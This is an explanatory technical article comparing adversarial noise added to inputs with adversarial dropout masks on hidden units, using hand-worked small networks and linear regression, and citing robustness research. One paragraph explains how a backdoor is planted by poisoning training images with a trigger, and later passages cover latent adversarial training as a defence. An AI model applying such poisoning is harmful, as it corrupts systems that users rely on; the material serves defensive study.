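# Adversarial noise on inputs and on hidden units: how the two ways of training a neural network differ

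## Where the noise goes and what form it takes

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately harmful changes do less damage to its output. At every step, an algorithm looks for the change, within a size limit, that most increases the network's error. The network then trains on the altered example, either instead of the original or alongside it. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, where the change is a faint pattern added to the pixels. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which applies the method to models that combine images and text, still describes it as one of the most widely used defences against such attacks.

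Besides the pixels, noise can be applied to the numbers that the network computes between input and output. It can also switch some of those numbers off instead of adding something to them. Where the noise goes and what form it takes determine what the network gains and whether the noise affects the output roughly linearly.

### Layers, loss and gradient

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The units between input and output are hidden units, and the number a hidden unit produces for a given input is its activation. Here, x stands for the input, h for the activations of one hidden layer and θ for all the weights.

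A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a network with weights θ and input x lies from the right answer y. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity it depends on. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation, the method used to compute this gradient, also gives the gradient with respect to the input or the activations, which attackers need, and this takes little extra computation.

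### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a single weighted sum to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. If a unit has weights w, noise δ on its inputs changes the sum by w·δ. If each component of δ is limited to size r (many papers write it ε), the noise that raises the sum most pushes every component by the full r, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum rises by r·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays fixed.

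A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the worst noise changes the weighted sum by about 9.6. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out and typically changes the sum by about 0.17. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial noise, both in attacks and in training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of 0.25. Training with random noise of that size left the error on such examples at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on how they drew the noise.

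Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) locates the boundaries between the pieces and reports that an input and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces, with markedly more boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one. So the loss is not linear across the step the attacker takes. The gradient can still point in a harmful direction, as the attacks' success shows, but it does not reliably predict how much harm a larger step will do.

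### A minimum over weights of a maximum over noise

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. For images it is usually an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all δ whose components are at most r in absolute value. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the worst noise for a given input. The outer minimum is the training. If the value of the whole expression is small, then on average over the data the network has a small loss under every allowed perturbation, including those that no known attack produces.

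The trouble lies in the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, settles for one step:

δ = r · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear in the input over the whole budget, and it gives the true worst case if that assumption holds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the losses on the clean and altered examples. The error on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

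Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point near x. Each step moves the point by α in the direction of the sign of the gradient, then clips the result back into the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, letting each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign attack, and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points.

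Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large noise budget overfit to the narrow range of examples it produces and show no robustness against projected gradient descent. When the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that both methods find much the same noise, so the fast gradient sign method, which takes less compute, is sufficient.

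Taking many steps does not guarantee finding the true maximum either. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has good experimental support, but it does not rule out isolated points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

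In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) defined the attack against the model's own current prediction instead of the true label. The inner problem is to find the δ within the budget that moves the predicted probabilities for x + δ furthest from those for x. Training then penalises that distance. Since the calculation uses no labels, the method also works on unlabelled data, and Miyato and colleagues wanted it mainly to get better accuracy from few labels.

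At δ = 0, the predictions with and without noise are the same, so the distance between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A first-order approximation therefore can't be used to find the direction of noise that increases the distance most. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature, which they estimated with the power method, a standard iterative technique. Training this way took at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

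### Masks

Random dropout applies multiplicative noise to a network's units. At each training step, it draws a mask ε for a layer, with one entry per unit, and replaces the activations h with h ⊙ ε, the unit-by-unit product. Each entry is 0 with some probability p and 1 otherwise, so a random selection of units is set to zero. The usual purpose is to reduce overfitting by stopping units from relying too closely on one another. Goodfellow and colleagues list dropout among the general remedies that do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

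Adversarial dropout picks the most harmful mask instead of a random one. Park, Park and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) and contrasted it with ordinary adversarial training. They wrote that additive noise on the input is linear, while adversarial dropout could be a nonlinear perturbation when applied to several layers. But this comparison also moves the noise from the input to the hidden units, replaces addition with multiplication, and goes from one layer to several, and any of these changes might be responsible for the difference.

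Place and form, at least, are easy to pull apart, because each combination of the two exists as a method.

| | Added noise | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| **On the input** | Fast gradient sign training: x + δ | Worst-case deletion of input features: x ⊙ ε |
| **On hidden units** | Latent adversarial training: h + δ | Adversarial dropout: h ⊙ ε |

Worst-case deletion assumes an adversary who blanks out the few input features that matter most to the prediction. Latent adversarial training adds worst-case noise to the activations.

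Switching off a hidden unit with activation hᵢ is the same as adding −hᵢ to it, so for a given input any mask can be rewritten as additive noise. However, an additive ℓ∞ budget lets every unit move by up to the same amount in either direction, whereas a mask can only set a unit to zero. This is a large change for a strongly active unit and no change for one already at zero. The size of the change a mask makes therefore depends on the input and on the weights in earlier layers, and training can alter it.

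### What an attacker controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change. In the usual one for image classifiers, the attacker knows the network's weights but can change only the input, and only within the budget. Someone who sends a picture to a deployed classifier can't directly change its hidden units. Someone who downloads a model and runs it can, which matters more for language models. Noise on hidden units is therefore normally used to train the network, not to simulate the attack.

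Training on hidden noise could still protect against input attacks. Every change to the input produces some change in the activations, so if the training noise covers all the activation changes an attacker can produce this way, robustness to hidden noise implies robustness to input attacks. But there is no general reason why it should cover them all. A small change to the pixels can grow from layer to layer until it exceeds the limit on the hidden noise. Training can also make that limit meaningless, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that when activations have no upper bound, networks trained on hidden noise learn very large activations, and noise of a fixed size then has little effect. They usually got better results by perturbing the input. Earlier work on a network with bounded, sigmoid units had got better results by perturbing the hidden layers, and Goodfellow and colleagues called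 the results inconsistent. Most of that comparison concerned error on clean test data, which is weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker with access to training plants in a network to make it misbehave when a trigger appears. For instance, the attacker might add a few hundred pictures to the training data, each with a small white square in one corner and the label "cat". The trained network classifies normal pictures well but labels any picture with the square as a cat. A trigger works on almost any input and need not be small. With an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker exploits a weakness that nobody planted and usually computes new noise for each input. A defender who suspects a backdoor does not know what the trigger looks like, which is one reason to search with noise on the hidden units instead of the pixels.

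### How robust image classifiers are now

The usual test of robustness to input attacks is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack score unless some other attack has pushed it lower. An ordinary network scores 94.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.7%. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four classifiers on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet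 images, and the strongest got 79.7% right when the images were clean and 62.3% under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had already reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. It also found that the ten most robust models are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100, though part of that gap comes from differences in architecture.

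These figures hold for one kind of attack at one budget. Reznik and colleagues found that classifiers robust to small noise still did not share human category boundaries. They generated images on which pairs of these classifiers disagreed and asked people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated for its own pairs, each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

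A fixed test can also overstate a defence's robustness, so RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. One such attack cut the CIFAR-10 score of MeanSparse, a method that modifies the activations of an already robust network, from 75.3% to 73.1%. The standard test was enough to distinguish two methods from 2019 that work on hidden layers. On the same leaderboard, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* has a robust accuracy of 49.1%, five points above Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture, while *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* has 0.3%.

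## A small network worked by hand: when perturbations add up across layers

Park and colleagues contrast additive input noise, which they call "linear in nature", with masks on several layers, but they don't define "linear". The wording resembles that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who presented their attack as a "linear perturbation of non-linear models".

"Linear" can mean three things here. It can mean that an attacker adds the noise to the activations instead of multiplying them by it. It can mean that the output changes in proportion to the noise, so that doubling the noise doubles the change. Or it can mean that perturbing two layers together changes the output by the sum of what each perturbation does alone. Additive noise is linear in the first sense by definition, but whether it is linear in the other two depends on the network, as an example with four hidden units can show.

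### Without activation functions

The network takes a single number x. Its first hidden layer is h₁ = (a, b), with a = 2x and b = x. Its second is h₂ = (c, d), with c = a + b and d = a − b. In matrix form, h₂ = W₂h₁, where W₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output is c + 2d. For x = 1, h₁ = (2, 1), h₂ = (3, 1) and the output is 5.

There is no ReLU yet, so each layer only forms weighted sums. Adding (−1, 0) to h₁ lowers a from 2 to 1. Then c = 2 and d = 0, and the output falls to 2, a change of −3. Adding (−1, 0) to h₂ instead lowers c by 1 and changes the output by −1. With both at once, h₂ becomes (2, 0) and then (1, 0), and the output is 1. The change is −4, the sum of −3 and −1. Doubling the noise doubles each change. Additive noise is therefore linear here in all three senses, even though it acts on two layers. So the number of layers can't by itself make a perturbation non-linear.

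The effects of masks, by contrast, do not simply add. Switching off a turns h₁ into (0, 1) and h₂ into (1, −1), so the output falls from 5 to −1, a change of −6. Switching off c leaves an output of 2d = 2, a change of −3. Switching off both gives an output of −2, a change of −7, although the separate changes sum to −9. The cross term is the joint change minus the sum of the separate changes, here −7 − (−9) = 2.

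The 2 has a simple origin. A path runs from the input through one unit in each layer to the output, and its value is the input times the weights along the way. This network has four paths:

| Path | Value |
|---|---|
| through a and c | 2 · 1 · 1 = 2 |
| through a and d | 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 |
| through b and c | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 |
| through b and d | 1 · (−1) · 2 = −2 |

The path values sum to the output, 5. Switching off a removes 2 + 4 = 6, and switching off c removes 2 + 1 = 3. Both totals include the path through a and c, which can be removed only once. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, similarly splits the output of any linear network into the activation of a chosen unit times the weight of all paths leaving it, plus the values of all paths that avoid it. For c, that is 3 · 1 + 2. Once a is off, the activation of c is 1 instead of 3, so switching off c then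 removes only 1.

For any two masked units in different layers, the cross term is the value of the paths through both, and it can have either sign. Switching off b raises the output by 1, and switching off d lowers it by 2. Switching off both lowers it by 3 rather than 1, because the path through both contributes −2. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that switching off b does no harm. For a and d, the cross term is positive. Switching off d alone lowers the output by 2, but once a is off, d is negative, and switching it off as well raises the output from −1 to 1.

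This matters when searching for the worst mask. Suppose an attacker wants the lowest output and may switch off one unit in the first layer and up to two in the second. If the attacker judges each unit separately, a, c and d all look worth switching off, with a predicted total change of −11. Doing so gives an output of 0, a change of only −5. Leaving d on gives −7.

### Small scalings and full masks

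The cross term is small when the multiplicative noise is small. Suppose that instead of switching a and c off, an attacker shrinks each by a fraction t, multiplying it by 1 − t. The path through both units shrinks twice, and the output changes by

−9t + 2t²

At t = 0.1, the change is −0.88, while the sum of the separate effects predicts −0.90. At t = 1, a full mask, the change is −7 and the prediction is −9. The gradient at t = 0 gives only the prediction of −9, so a first-order approximation is good for slight scaling but poor for switching units off. A mask can't be applied slightly, because t is either 0 or 1 for each unit.

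A mask can be limited to a small share of the units. If all paths had the same value, masking a fraction q of the units in each of two layers would delete 2q − q² of the output. For q = 5%, that is 9.75%, compared with 10% for the sum of the separate effects. A tight limit on the number of masked units can therefore keep cross terms small in a wide network. Their size depends on which units are masked, and a search for the worst mask tends to pick units that contribute a lot to the output.

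Masking only one layer of this network produces no cross term, because no path passes through two units of the same layer. Switching off c changes the output by −3, switching off d changes it by −2, and switching off both changes it by −5. The effects of masking units in the last hidden layer also add up in non-linear networks, because only a weighted sum comes after that layer. In their MNIST experiments, Park and colleagues masked only the final hidden layer, so the masks acted linearly on the class scores, which the softmax function then turns into probabilities. Non-linearity across layers therefore can't explain why adversarial dropout worked in those experiments.

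The loss is still non-linear. Suppose the network decides between two classes and the output is the score for the correct one, so the correct class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−output)). The loss is 0.007 at an output of 5. Switching off c raises it by 0.120, switching off d by 0.042, and switching off both by 0.686, more than four times the sum of the separate increases. Additive noise that lowers the score by the same amounts has the same effect on the loss. If "non-linear" refers to the loss, it does not distinguish masks from additive noise.

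### With a ReLU

If the second layer applies a ReLU, c becomes zero when a + b is negative, and d becomes zero when a − b is negative. For x = 1, a + b and a − b are both positive, so the output is still 5.

Adding (−1, 0) to h₁ changes the output by −3, as before. Adding (−2, 0) makes a − b equal to −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The output is then 1, a change of −4 instead of −6. The effect is no longer proportional to the size of the noise, even though the noise acts on only one layer and there is no masking.

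Additive noise at two places can now have a cross term as well. Lowering a by 1 lowers the output by 3. Lowering a − b by 1 just before the ReLU makes d zero and lowers the output by 2. Both changes together lower it by only 3, because the change in a already brings d to zero and the ReLU discards any further decrease. The effects of noise on h₁ and noise added to h₂ after the ReLU do add up exactly, again because only a weighted sum follows.

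| Network | Perturbations | Separate changes | Joint change | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ReLU | add −1 to a; add −1 to c | −3, −1 | −4 | 0 |
| No ReLU | switch off a; switch off c | −6, −3 | −7 | 2 |
| No ReLU | switch off c; switch off d | −3, −2 | −5 | 0 |
| ReLU on h₂ | add −1 to a; add −1 to d before the ReLU | −3, −2 | −3 | 2 |
| ReLU on h₂ | switch off a; switch off c | −4, −3 | −5 | 2 |

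The sum over paths also works for a ReLU network if each path's value includes a gate, 1 or 0, for every unit on it. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) uses this form to study what the gates contribute to learning. A dropout mask is a second set of gates. An attacker sets the mask directly, while the ReLU gates depend on the activations, so noise can open or close them. As long as no gate changes, the network is linear and the effects of additive noise add up exactly.

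Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the effect of input noise on one handwritten 4. As they moved the image along the direction of their attack, the scores for the ten digits followed segments that looked straight, with bends between them. So additive input noise is linear in form, and its effect is roughly linear over short distances.

When additive noise is large, activation functions can make its effect non-linear. Masks on several layers produce cross terms in the class scores even without activation functions, but masks on the last hidden layer alone do not.

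### Any number of layers

The results for the network without a ReLU hold at any depth. Take a linear network with n weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, and add noise δ₀ to the input and δₖ to each hidden layer k. The output is

Wₙ⋯W₁x + Wₙ⋯W₁δ₀ + Wₙ⋯W₂δ₁ + … + Wₙδₙ₋₁

Each noise vector has a term of its own, and no term contains two of them. The effects add up exactly, however large the noise is. With masks, the output is

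WₙBₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁⋯B₁W₁x

where Bₖ is a matrix with the mask of layer k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The masks multiply one another. Writing each Bₖ as the identity matrix minus the part that the mask deletes, and then multiplying out, gives one term for every combination of masked layers. Two masked layers give one cross term. Ten give 1,013, alongside ten terms that involve a single layer.

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, worked out how this product affects training with random dropout. If the loss is squared and the activations are scaled up to make up for the missing units, training with random masks amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty equal to the variance that the masks cause in the output. The penalty has separate parts for single layers, pairs of layers, triples and so on, with factors λ, λ², λ³ and so on. Here λ = (1 − θ)/θ, and θ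 is the probability of keeping a unit.

In the four-unit network, the penalty is 50λ + 25λ², where the 25λ² term comes from the pair of layers. If training keeps 90% of the units, λ is 1/9 and this term is about 5% of the penalty. If training keeps half of them, λ is 1 and the term is a third of the penalty. The factor λ² corresponds to t² in the earlier case of a single pair of units.

Random additive noise produces no such combinations in a linear network. If every hidden unit receives independent noise of variance σ², the first layer's noise adds (9 + 1)σ² to the output variance and the second layer's adds (1 + 4)σ², for a total of 15σ². Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the corresponding penalty for smooth non-linear networks. It has one term per layer plus a remainder that collects everything non-linear. In their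 networks with six layers of 256 units, the remainder was smaller than the layer-by-layer part from the start of training through the first 100 steps. Networks trained with the layer-by-layer penalty followed much the same course as networks trained with noise.

That is encouraging for the layer-by-layer view, but averaging over random noise lets positive and negative deviations cancel, while an attacker looks for the direction in which they don't cancel. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports cases in ReLU networks in which the penalty from random dropout grows exponentially with depth, while the usual penalty on squared weights grows linearly.

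### Small additive noise on several layers

For adversarial noise, the general statement comes from Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, a method that adds worst-case noise to the input and to some hidden layers at once. Their Proposition 1 concerns the total disturbance that reaches the last hidden layer. If K is the set of layers that receive noise, with the input as layer 0, the disturbance is

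the sum over k in K of Jₖδₖ, plus higher-order terms

Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k, a table of the rates at which each activation in the last hidden layer changes with each activation in layer k. In the network without a ReLU, the Jacobian of h₁ is W₂. Noise of (−1, 0) on h₁ changes h₂ by (−1, −1). Adding noise of (−1, 0) to h₂ brings its total change to (−2, −1), and the output weights of 1 and 2 convert this to the change of −4 found above.

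The proof adapts an exact formula from Camuto and colleagues. In that formula, the noise at each layer is the fresh noise added there plus a complete Taylor series in the noise arriving from the layer below, so the network must be infinitely differentiable. In the squared and higher-power terms of that series, noise from one layer multiplies noise from another. Park and Lee keep only the first-order term at each layer and repeat the step up to the last hidden layer. They assume that the noise is small and that the second derivatives of each layer with respect to the earlier ones are finite.

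Under those assumptions, perturbations at different layers approximately add up in non-linear networks too. The proposition doesn't specify how small the perturbations must be for the approximation to be good. A ReLU has no second derivative at the point where it switches between zero and positive, which breaks the second assumption. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so the formula is exact for a ReLU network until the noise switches a unit on or off. In the example, that happens once the noise lowers *a* by more than 1. Lowering *a* by 2 changes the output by −4, but the formula gives −6.

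The practical gain is that the attack separates by layer. If effects add up, the worst noise for one layer doesn't depend on the noise at the others. Park and Lee set

δₖ = ηₖ · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to hₖ)

where ηₖ is the budget for layer k. One pass of backpropagation yields all these gradients together. In the network without a ReLU, with a budget r for every hidden unit, the noise that lowers the output most is (−r, r) on h₁ and (−r, −r) on h₂. The changes are −4r and −3r, and no joint search can do better than −7r.

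In general, the same shortcut doesn't work for masks, because the proposition assumes small noise and a mask removes the whole activation of each unit it switches off.

### Cross terms in trained networks

The size of cross terms in a trained network has to be measured. Most available measurements come from language models, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from one layer to the next.

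Very small additive noise behaves as the proposition predicts. *Chaos in reason* (2026) displaced the representation of a single token (a word or piece of a word) and followed the disturbance through the layers. In the middle of the network, the size of the disturbance scaled as the initial displacement to the power 0.993. A power of 1, which would mean the two are proportional, is within the margin of error.

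Larger additive noise at a single layer of a large language model can have a strongly non-linear effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activations to another's and found wide regions where the output hardly changed, separated by boundaries where it changed sharply. A path between two prompts usually crossed one such boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network changed sign, so no single gate accounts for the sharp change. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the flat regions are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the point of measurement, so depth makes the effect more non-linear.

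For masks, the closest evidence is from experiments that remove whole components. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass contributions of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07. In each of four groups of neighbouring layers, the joint increase was between 15% and 33% of the sum of the separate increases. In four groups of layers spaced further apart, it was between 96% and 103%, so the separate effects came close to adding up.

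Adding up separate effects can also underestimate the combined effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from GPT-2 small, an early language model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. This cut the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, from 2.57, while the effects of removing each head separately summed to only 0.67. Some of these heads are backups that matter mainly when the primary ones are missing, so removing either kind alone understates its importance. Similarly, b and d in the small network do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, but that may not hold for heads chosen by a search for the most harmful mask.

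*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured cross terms between pairs of early layers in the same model, replacing the removed outputs with averages instead of zeros, and also found that one layer partly compensates for others. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found non-negligible cross terms between components in different layers of a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

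### A mask as additive noise

Multiplying a whole layer's activations h by a mask ε is equivalent to adding the noise (ε − 1) ⊙ h. For example, switching off a adds (−2, 0) to h₁. Camuto and colleagues likewise rewrite random multiplicative noise as additive noise whose spread is proportional to each activation.

Masking a unit whose output is 0 therefore has no effect. In the ReLU version of the network, lowering a by 2 sets d to 0. No mask on h₂ can then change d, but adding 1 to d raises the output by 2. Additive noise can make a network respond to a feature absent from the input. A mask can only hide features that are present, although hiding one may activate others in later layers.

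Goodfellow and colleagues saw networks learn very large activations under additive hidden noise, but these don't help against masks. If we multiply the weights into h₁ by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but h₁ becomes (20, 10). Lowering a by 1 now changes the output by −0.3 instead of −3, but switching off a still changes it by −6. Mianjy and Arora prove the matching result for random dropout in deep linear networks, where such rescaling leaves every part of the penalty unchanged.

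### Hidden states that no input can produce

Every input to the small network gives h₁ = (2x, x), so the first activation is always twice the second. Switching off unit a at x = 1 gives (0, 1), which no input can produce. The closest any input comes is (0.4, 0.2), at x = 0.2. The network outputs 1 for that input, but −1 when a is switched off at x = 1.

Additive noise, like a mask, can put the hidden layer in a state that no input produces. For example, adding (−1, 0) to h₁ gives (1, 1). If an attacker can change x by at most 0.1, h₁ changes by at most (0.2, 0.1) and the output by at most 0.5. Noise of up to 0.2 on each unit of h₁ covers all those changes, but it also allows (1.8, 1.2), which lowers the output by 0.8. A network trained on that noise has to be robust to states that no attacker can produce through the input, which may reduce its accuracy.

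In *Dropout as data augmentation*, Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015) searched for inputs that reproduce the effect of random masks. Starting from a training image, they used gradient descent to search for another image whose unmasked activations matched the masked activations of the first. They showed that when several layers are masked, a single input is very unlikely to match all of them exactly. If the input reproduces one layer's masked activations, the next layer computes its activations from these without a mask. The results match that layer's masked activations only if its mask spares every active unit. With 1,000 units, 15% of them active, and a mask that keeps each unit with probability one half, the chance of this is less than 10⁻⁴⁵.

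In networks with two hidden layers, Bouthillier and colleagues found images that approximately reproduced dropout's effect on both layers at once. Training on those images without dropout gave about the same accuracy as dropout on MNIST and slightly better accuracy on CIFAR-10. They cautioned that this might hold only for relatively small networks. Their dropout masks were also random, and an adversarial mask might be harder to imitate with an input.

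Noise on hidden units can produce states that no input can, which can be a reason to train on it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that this extra freedom may help to cover failures that developers have not found by searching through inputs. They also limit the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest activation in the current batch, to lower the risk of training on states that have no bearing on real behaviour.

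Casper and colleagues assume that the map from one layer to the next is typically not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every possible state of the next layer. Whether this is true depends on the architecture. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that two-layer networks with ReLU or the similar GeLU function are not almost always surjective, but that blocks of the kind common in language models are. Such a block computes f(LN(x)) + x, where LN rescales x to a standard size. The first term therefore stays bounded while x ranges over the whole space, so the sum can reach any point.

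Their result assumes that the input can be any list of real numbers. Users of a language model can only type text, which limits the hidden states they can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, which studies steering, the practice of adding a fixed vector to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Prompts produce only countably many states in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. The proof covers random vectors and vectors extracted in the usual way, from the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

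A proof that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state does not rule out a prompt that comes very close, so Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three language models. The steered states stayed far from any state the researchers could produce with text, and prompts built from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered responses. Making a model misbehave by steering it therefore does not show that a prompt can do the same.

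## Linear regression: the penalty each kind of noise amounts to

Linear regression has a single layer, so it has no cross terms between layers, and any difference between additive noise and masks must come from the form of the noise. Park and colleagues compare the two on this model in the discussion section of their paper, applying both to the input. The model predicts a number y with the weighted sum x·w. The residual is e = y − x·w, and the loss is e². Noise on the input changes the residual, and the resulting increase in the loss acts as a penalty on the weights during training.

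### Additive noise

Suppose noise may change each feature by at most δ, which in this section is a single number and not a vector. As with the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, the most effective noise moves every feature by the full δ. This shifts the residual by δ‖w‖₁ in either direction, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss rises most when the shift moves the residual away from zero:

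(|e| + δ‖w‖₁)² = e² + 2δ|e|‖w‖₁ + δ²‖w‖₁²

The fast gradient sign method finds this noise exactly unless the residual is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −2ew, so a step of δ along its sign changes every feature in the direction that moves the residual further from zero. When the residual is zero, the gradient is also zero and the method adds no noise, although the worst noise would raise the loss to δ²‖w‖₁².

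Park and colleagues derive the same three terms. They call the second L1 regularisation and the third L2 regularisation, the standard names for penalties on the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of the squared weights. Both labels are only approximate. The strength of the second term varies with the residual, so badly fitted data points count for more. They write the third term as a quadratic form in w, with a matrix built from the signs of the gradients. Multiplying it out gives δ²‖w‖₁² for each data point, which contains the square of the L1 norm, not the sum of the squared weights. With two weights of 1, the squared L1 norm is 4 and the sum of squares is 2.

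*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the formula. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the noise instead of on each feature, for example, the Euclidean length of w replaces ‖w‖₁. With a limit on each feature, training closely resembles the Lasso, a method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared loss and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the penalty varied. The best setting for the Lasso depends on how noisy the values of y are, while a good δ can be chosen without knowing this. The factor |e| helps explain the difference, because noisier data leave larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty.

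Park and colleagues remark that learning becomes infeasible when δ is large. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact threshold. The all-zero weight vector is optimal once δ reaches maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / Σᵢ|yᵢ|, where j ranges over the features. If there are more features than data points and some weights fit the data exactly, adversarial training still fits every point exactly when δ is below another threshold. Among the exact fits, it picks the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁.

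So far, every data point has had the same budget. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) lets the adversary divide a shared budget among the data points. If the limit applies to the root mean square of the individual budgets, the adversary gives the largest budgets to the points with the largest residuals, and the problem becomes the square-root Lasso, an older method that also needs no estimate of the noise in y.

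### Dropped features

Dropping feature j removes its contribution xⱼwⱼ from the prediction, so the residual changes by +xⱼwⱼ. Dropping a set S of features gives the loss

(e + Σ xⱼwⱼ)² = e² + 2e Σ xⱼwⱼ + (Σ xⱼwⱼ)²

where the sums run over the features in S. The adversary may drop at most k features. Park and colleagues write this limit as ‖ε − 1‖₂ ≤ k, which taken literally would allow k² dropped features, but their derivation treats k as the number of features.

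They draw two differences from the formulas, the first of which concerns the scale of the features. The additive penalty depends on the weights, δ and the residual, but not otherwise on the size of the features, so noise of size δ does as much harm to a feature whose value is 0 as to one whose value is 100. Dropping a feature, by contrast, has no effect if its value is 0 and can have a large effect if its value is 100.

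The other difference is which weights contribute to the penalty. With additive noise, every non-zero weight adds to the penalty on every data point. With a mask, only the weights of the dropped features contribute, at most k of them, and these can differ from one data point to the next. If no deletion would raise the loss on a data point, that point adds no penalty.

### Where the gradient picks the wrong feature

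With weights w = (2, −1, 0.25), a data point x = (1, 4, 4) and a target y = −0.5, the prediction is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so the residual is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3.25, so additive noise with δ = 0.1 can raise the residual to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.25 = 0.825 and the loss to about 0.68.

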